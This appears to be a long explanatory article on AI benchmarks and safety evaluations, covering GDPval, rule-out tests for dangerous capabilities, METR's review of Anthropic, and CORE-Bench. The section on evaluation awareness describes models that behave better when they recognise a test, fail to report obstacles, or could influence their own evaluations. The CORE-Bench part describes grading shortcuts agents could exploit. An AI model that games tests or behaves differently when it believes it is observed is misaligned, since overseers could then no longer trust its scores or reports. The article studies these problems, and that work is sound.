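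Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference will be bad at revising its drafts and would also be a bad grader.

It is unclear how much the 17-point gap shows. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, a single task on which one model scores 50 points higher moves the average by 4.5 points. Another test from the same month ranks the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, though they found it bad at software engineering. They think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because much of that work can't justify the price of a top model.

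Both rankings could be right, since the tasks have little in common. A buyer would learn more by trying ten tasks from their own office than by reading either average.

### CRUX and other one-off trials

Some researchers have stopped using a fixed set of tasks. Epoch AI describes CRUX as a collaboration of researchers who evaluate AI in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically. The group also collects other people's earlier one-off experiments.

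Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* is one such experiment. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents real tasks from his own job, such as rebuilding the interactive web page for a complex economic model, or analysing a dataset and writing an article good enough to publish. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade. His trial later grew into a larger Epoch study.

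Another was an experiment at Anthropic, in which Nicholas Carlini had AI build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Adamczewski says on Epoch AI's podcast that his impression is that Carlini stopped largely on gut feeling, once attempts to make the compiler faster began introducing bugs. Carlini may also have set himself a spending limit of about $20,000.

A trial like this can prove that something is possible, and a failure can show where the work went wrong, but a single attempt can't give a success rate. The trial is also hard to repeat fairly, because another researcher might have stopped work on the compiler sooner, or paid for another month and got a better compiler.

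### What human grading costs

OpenAI had each model do every GDPval task three times, and three experts graded each result. With 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly a working year of one person's time.

The Remote Labor Index takes much less time to grade. Evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes per judgment, or about 137 hours for three judgments on all 240 projects. That is very little time to judge 29 hours of work, but it was probably enough in 2025, when most failures were obvious. Burnham mentions a model that was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. It may not be enough now. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring so well that the fault, carelessly rounded prongs around the stone, is visible only on closer inspection.

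The graders' higher reported agreement on the Remote Labor Index (94.4%, against 71% on GDPval) doesn't show that its grading is more reliable. Nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. When its evaluators compared two AI deliverables, they agreed in 56.9% of cases, against 33% for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the work gets harder to judge.

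GDPval's experts may have reacted to style as well as substance. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the comparisons weren't completely blind. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its layouts and accuracy more carefully raised its win rate by 5 points.

### AI judges

Using a model to do the grading can save money. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

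The Center for AI Safety gave a judge of this kind a harder test. It built an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate on four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%, then ran the agent on two models they hadn't used for the adjustment.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
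|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its figures made automation look two to three times as far along as it was.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, and today's agents are weak at using such programs, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

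An average agreement rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because a judge whose mistakes all favour the newest models can agree with people as often as one whose mistakes cancel out. AI judges are therefore much safer for ranking models than for deciding whether a model has reached some level. Artificial Analysis uses one only for ranking. In its version of GDPval, Gemini 3 Pro compares models with each other, not with human work.

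Tasks with checkable results are cheap to grade because they don't need a judge. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 professional tasks of this kind. The top six models pass between 41% and 45.9% of them, a spread of six tasks. Chance alone could put two equally good models about 12 points apart, so the test can't yet separate the top six.

Tests graded by people also go out of date. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on live web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One task requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model tested today can look up what happened.

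### Why better scores may not mean more output

Adamczewski says on the podcast that OpenAI presented GDPval as a kind of leading indicator of automation, and that productivity statistics haven't supported this. Burnham says, much as he does about GPQA, that a high score only supports a claim about similar self-contained tasks. He thinks the name misled people, and that expecting whole jobs to disappear would have been foolish.

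OpenAI's own paper gives one reason why the gains might be small. Suppose an expert lets the model try a task, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, but with a win rate of 39% the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time and made the process slower. On these numbers a model saves no time at all until it wins about 28% of the time, and even at 74% the work goes a little less than twice as fast.

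Software provides the best field evidence so far, because programmers leave a public record of what they do. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

This could happen even if all the extra code was good. If writing code had taken 36% of the work that goes into a release, and things like planning, review and testing took the rest, then making the coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. But the same figures would also fit if much of the extra code was worthless, or if developers put more into each release. Downloads are even harder to interpret, since people don't need more apps just because developers can make them faster.

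The study shows that output can grow far more slowly than activity, so a higher task score doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in production. It doesn't show that the benchmark scores are inaccurate for the tasks they cover. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models working alone on finished briefs, while the field study follows people who use AI and still have to decide what to build. The field study also covers only software, and accountants or architects may have different bottlenecks.

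## Safety tests: dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour

People use benchmarks of paid work to judge whether a model is useful, but developers also have to run separate tests to judge whether it is dangerous. Some cover dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and developers generally hope for low scores on them. Others cover behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a criminal's request or oversteps its instructions.

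### Tests that a model should fail

In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. Developers use these tests because they can rarely test the capability itself. Nobody can safely let a volunteer try to build a weapon with a model's help, and a company would have to employ a model as a junior researcher for months to find out whether it could replace one. So developers choose shorter, easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do.

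A pass on a dangerous-capability test is much weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the capability, and that a model with it would pass the test 98% of the time. If half of the models without the capability also pass, a failure cuts the chance to 0.4% and a pass raises it to 18%. As models improve, more of those without the capability pass too. Once 95% of them do, a pass raises the chance only from 10% to 10.3%, and the developer no longer has the reassurance that a failure would have given.

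A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model did as well as it could. A coding benchmark that rejects correct solutions makes models look less able than they are, which is mostly a nuisance. In a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, the same fault makes a model look safer than it is. Memorised answers would raise the score, so at worst they would cause a false alarm.

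Developers publish the results of these tests in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions from several points in training, including some without the safety training that makes models refuse requests, and counted the highest score any version achieved. This is a sensible precaution, but testers must also decide how much help to give the model through its scaffold, the software that runs it and gives it tools. On one AI-research test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance, so a failure with the standard scaffold would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

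### How Anthropic's tests ran out

By the time Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, several of the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous capabilities could no longer do so. The model solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of CyberGym, another security test, with one attempt. Allowing 30 attempts is lenient, but it suits this purpose because attackers can also try again. Anthropic said that all its cyber tests were saturated and that it could no longer use them to track progress, though "saturated" describes Cybench better than CyberGym. Its staff had also seen the model do things that the tests didn't cover.

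The tests of AI research mattered more because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risk, then set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic had chosen in advance the scores below which it could simply rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on its staff's impressions of the model on long tasks and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job.

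A survey of 16 people is a weak replacement. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of the staff thinking otherwise. Some respondents also thought the model could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

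METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work. A threshold based on replacing a junior researcher could miss that speedup. In the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July, the threshold is instead based on how fast the company's models are improving.

The automated research tests stopped being useful with Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of its system card, the model beat the best human results on every one of them. In one task, speeding up a piece of code, its best version ran 399 times as fast as the original, compared with 252 times for Opus 4.5 and 190 times for the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still couldn't replace its research staff, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier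 model.

In biology, Anthropic already relied more on people. In one trial, Opus 4.6 helped experts slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it still made critical errors that left the resulting protocols unworkable. Anthropic took this as grounds for a rule-out, though a less clear one than it wanted. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined automated tests with expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, and two uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps its users.

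By September 2026 the reasoning had changed again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons and adds safeguards. It rules out the ability to help with novel ones because Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses that had already led Anthropic to rule out that ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

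This is still rule-out reasoning, since the model fails at something the dangerous task seems to require. But experts now have to decide which weaknesses are enough to rule out the danger, and a reader can't check that decision as easily as a score. In November, Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

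Some of the evidence is now an argument without a score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its case on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) as eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument like this can't saturate, but any step can be wrong, and no single number summarises its strength.

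Testers also increasingly depend on the models they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models outscore experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. This could mean that they can guide a beginner through the work, or only that they can answer the questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

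The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as growing cells and copying DNA. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

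The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference.

The detailed results look slightly better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

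Models may have done so much better on paper for several reasons. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so low use alone probably doesn't explain the result.

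The main problem with using this trial to rule out a dangerous capability is that so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result here is reassuring, so a trial too small to detect a real effect can make the models look safer than they are. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

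The results are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, the same month as Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. Trials like this address a better question than written tests do, but developers have replaced the models by the time the results are published.

### From testing a model to investigating a company

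Staff surveys became important once the tests of AI research had saturated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that ideally a third party, rather than the company, should question the employees. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and also examined the company's internal data.

METR's usual tests are much narrower than its investigation of Anthropic. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In the investigation, METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which no test of a single model can show. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR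 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal composite index of benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the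 speed-up.

These figures are close to Anthropic's own threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In September, Anthropic had written that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

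Whether the threshold is met depends partly on how one reads the rule. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to produce the whole doubling. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 couldn't show whether the threshold was met on either reading.

The same ambiguity appeared in Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put it just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private measures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible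 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling overall progress would also imply a much larger effect on individual researchers, because their work is only one input alongside computing power for experiments and training, and because new ideas get harder to find as they use up the easy ones. Cotra makes rough assumptions about each of these factors and estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The two figures are close, but her estimate is very uncertain, and METR had already criticised this kind of self-report.

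Outsiders can't check most of the investigation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. This helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

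Some of the visible evidence favours trusting METR's investigation. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could decide not to invite METR again, and METR notes that it could lose access if it criticises redactions.

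The investigation lacked the main advantages of a benchmark, which are that anyone can repeat it and that it treats every company alike, but it provided data on models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with released models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The data on unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain.

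### Safety scores that measured ability

Scores on tests of behaviour can rise just because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, combined many language models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into one measure of general ability and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores followed general ability closely. More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on a test of ethical judgement. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. The paper's term for presenting such gains as progress on safety is "safetywashing".

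A safety test that correlates with general ability can still measure something useful, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods is more reliable. But its scores are little evidence of whether any safety work has succeeded. Some tests didn't follow this pattern. Scores on bias tests had little relation to ability, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they had more of it.

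Recent results separate the two more clearly. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, but it gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, its responses were safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. General ability can't explain these mixed results. As an agent without the extra safeguards of Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

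That last pair of results shows why a refusal rate needs a second score. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusing harmful requests but be useless. BioTIER, a benchmark from the non-profit SecureBio, uses 542 biology prompts written by specialists to measure both how often a model refuses hazardous prompts and how often it answers benign ones.

Even a balanced pair of scores may not stay accurate for long. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers over about a month. Most scores hardly changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. SecureBio had already found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A system card describes behaviour at launch, so it can go out of date even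 if the model's name stays the same.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of real tasks, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.1%, a fivefold improvement that comes entirely from recognising more tests.

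OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, are hard to interpret. The model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but OpenAI's system card also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. The lower rate of improper actions could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. A well-behaved model may recognise a test and act as it would have anyway, so more awareness doesn't prove that the good behaviour was faked.

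In tests of behaviour, evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a good score much more than the evidence from a bad one. In two of OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A model trying to look good would have little reason to do worse. In rule-out tests, however, the reassuring result is the informative one, as long as the model is really trying.

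The awareness itself is difficult to measure. The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on this measure. But other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less, which would make the count a worse measure.

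Anthropic also uses evidence that depends less on how convincing a test is. For Opus 4.6, it studied the model's behaviour in real use and looked for signs of particular behaviours in its internal workings. For the next generation, it made the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on the company's automated audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. It also reports that the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

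Realistic scenarios should make tests harder to recognise, but the August risk report still lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Sometimes a model's behaviour during a test is itself a warning, whatever score the model receives. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

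## CORE-Bench: what a saturated benchmark can still measure

When a benchmark saturates, developers usually retire it and move to a harder one, as they did with MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and each version of ARC-AGI. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "retire-and-replace" and argue that it wastes information. Two agents can solve the same share of tasks and still differ in cost, reliability and how much they help a person. Their case study is CORE-Bench, which several of them had helped build.

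### Rerunning a published paper

Scientists often publish the code and data behind a paper, but others can't always get the code to run. Software libraries change, files disappear and instructions leave out steps. In a 2022 challenge to reproduce machine-learning papers, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) turned this chore into a benchmark. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a site that stores research code in a form other people can run, and reserves 45 of them for testing. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten rounds of training. A task counts as solved only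 if every answer is correct.

To build the answer key, the team ran each paper's code three times and calculated the range in which a fourth result should fall 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can reproduce the code's results, not whether the paper is right. In September 2024 the best agent, which used a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

### Solved within a week

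Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold in late 2025, behind the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. That run cost $87, while the runs that scored 42% cost at least $153, according to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

Carlini also found faults in the grading. When the team's three runs had produced the same number, only that number was accepted, so an answer that differed in a distant decimal place counted as wrong. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. The team marked the model's answers to eight such tasks as correct and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. That raised the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

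The same model had gone from 42% to 95% in about a week, with 36 points coming from the switch to Claude Code and 17 from the grading. But Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The team wasn't sure why the two models differed. Anthropic may have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have hindered a more capable model.

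### Faults that only strong agents revealed

Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious runs in the agents' logs, then checked those runs by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. One question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key had the lowest.

They also found 20 tasks, including four of the 15, that an agent could solve with a shortcut. One asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. An agent could solve another by counting rows in a file that came with the paper.

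Of the 45 tasks, 31 had a fault, even though the team had run every paper's code by hand. Earlier agents hadn't revealed these faults because they usually got stuck on conflicting software versions before they could take a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader would reject. One task had produced the same answer in all three of the team's runs. After several agents had "failed" it, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

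The errors had lowered scores and the shortcuts had raised them, so it was unclear how well agents could do the work. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39 in the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent, solved all 39, and the next four each solved 38, or 97.4%. Shortcuts evidently weren't the main reason for the high scores.

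Nadgir and colleagues used another 19 tasks to test whether this success extended to other fields: ten in engineering, five in physics, and two each in economics and computer science. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, and they conclude that the saturation carries over. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because with so few tasks, their statistical test would have counted the top five agents as tied even if the fifth had scored 28 points below the first. They had also removed five tasks after inspecting agents' failures, which tends to raise scores.

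### What accuracy no longer showed

Scores on the corrected benchmark still differed widely between scaffolds. The table gives the share of the 39 tasks that each of three models solved, though the models' reasoning settings were not all the same.

| Model | Company's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
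| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher with OpenAI's Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent, the scaffold Opus 4.6 used to get its perfect score. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. On one task, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had already computed the right answer when its time ran out.

The scaffolds also led models to handle broken code differently. Codex CLI found the cause of the problem and fixed it in 82% of cases, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent. Agents that did this succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that gave up on the original code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. This gap in success rates was about the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrite code more often when a task is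 hard.

Other evidence about scaffolds is weaker. Opus 4.5 failed seven of the 39 tasks with OpenCode and seven with CORE-Agent. It failed only one task with both. Two agents that each failed seven tasks at random would also share about one failure, so the small overlap gives little support to Nadgir and colleagues' inference that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. The kinds of failure are more informative. OpenCode mostly ran out of time, gave up or couldn't install software, while CORE-Agent most often reported the wrong quantity.

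Cost separated some agents that accuracy couldn't. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

The researchers also ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. There were few wrong answers to test this on, perhaps 14 per agent, but the stated confidence would have given a user little help in deciding which results to check.

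### Reproducing papers with an agent's help

A scientist may care more about how much time an agent saves than about whether it can work alone. To measure the time saved, five members of Nadgir's team reproduced one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. The team randomly assigned who attempted which paper and whether they used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI or ordinary web search with no generative AI, with 25 sessions of each kind.

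Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for differences between papers and between people. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. Five sessions reached the three-hour limit, all of them without the agent. The analysis counts each of those as three hours, so the real time saving is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work once a person had started it.

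The participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, which could have affected how they worked. The experiment measured speed rather than correctness, although at least one attempt matched the published figure for 18 of the 20 papers. Someone who reproduces a result by hand also learns how the analysis works, and the time measurements don't capture that.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* that AI assistance gave teams no measurable advantage in checking social science papers, and that assisted teams detected fewer major errors. Their 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, describes 288 researchers in 103 randomly assigned teams.

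The two results are compatible because an agent can get code running sooner without helping anyone notice that the code is wrong. Brodeur's teams had to look for mistakes in the research, while Nadgir's participants only had to get one number out of the code. Brodeur's teams also used older, general-purpose models.

### Credit for more than a pass

CORE-Bench marks each task right or wrong, which suits its questions because a correct answer can't be improved on. On other benchmarks, an agent can do much better than the pass mark, but pass/fail marking gives it no extra credit. When Dong and colleagues re-marked ALE-Bench's programming contests as pass/fail, ten models that had formed three distinguishable groups all tied. They argue that pass/fail marking loses information in two ways.

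One problem is that the scores are too coarse. In September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified scored within 3.6 points of each other. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and this error rate varied between agents by more than the typical gap between adjacent agents in the ranking. The other problem is that the scores are capped. The models tied on ALE-Bench because they earned no extra points for beating the median human.

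A single pass mark is informative only about models whose ability is close to it, so raising it can help separate the strongest models but makes weaker ones harder to compare. When Dong and colleagues required a model to match the contest winner, the top ten newer models split into two groups. But 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

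They propose a graded score instead:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/B) / log(R/B)))

Here J is the quantity the task measures, such as a program's speed, B is a baseline, and R is the result of a strong reference solution, such as an expert's. Work that fails a basic validity check scores zero, however fast it is. Suppose the expert made a program four times as fast as the baseline, and passing requires matching the expert.

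| Speed relative to baseline | Pass/fail score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 2 |
| 64 times | 1 | 3 |
| 256 times | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm gives equal ratios equal credit, so doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. The limit of 3 keeps one odd task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a set of code-speed tasks, one expert's solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, and without the limit that task would have made up a third of the score. On ALE-Bench, the graded score again separated the newer top ten into three groups, and under it no older model scored zero on every task.

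Graded credit works only for tasks that produce a quantity, and many don't. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Graded credit also helps mainly when models pass too consistently for pass/fail marks to separate them. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail marks still separated the leading models, and the graded score made the differences less clear.

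### Old tasks or harder ones?

Measuring old tasks in new ways takes little work because the tasks already exist and people have had time to find their faults. It also helps buyers choose among agents that can all do the job, since they mainly need to know what the agents cost and how often they fail. Princeton University, which runs the CORE-Bench leaderboard, has stopped adding new models to *HAL*, its wider agent leaderboard, while the team works on measuring reliability.

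But some of the added measures will saturate along with accuracy. The CORE-Bench study took its reliability measures from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which defines an agent's consistency as the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task it always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. An agent with 50% accuracy can therefore have any consistency from 0 to 1, but the minimum is 0.74 at 93% accuracy and 0.88 at 97%, and at 100% consistency has to be 1.

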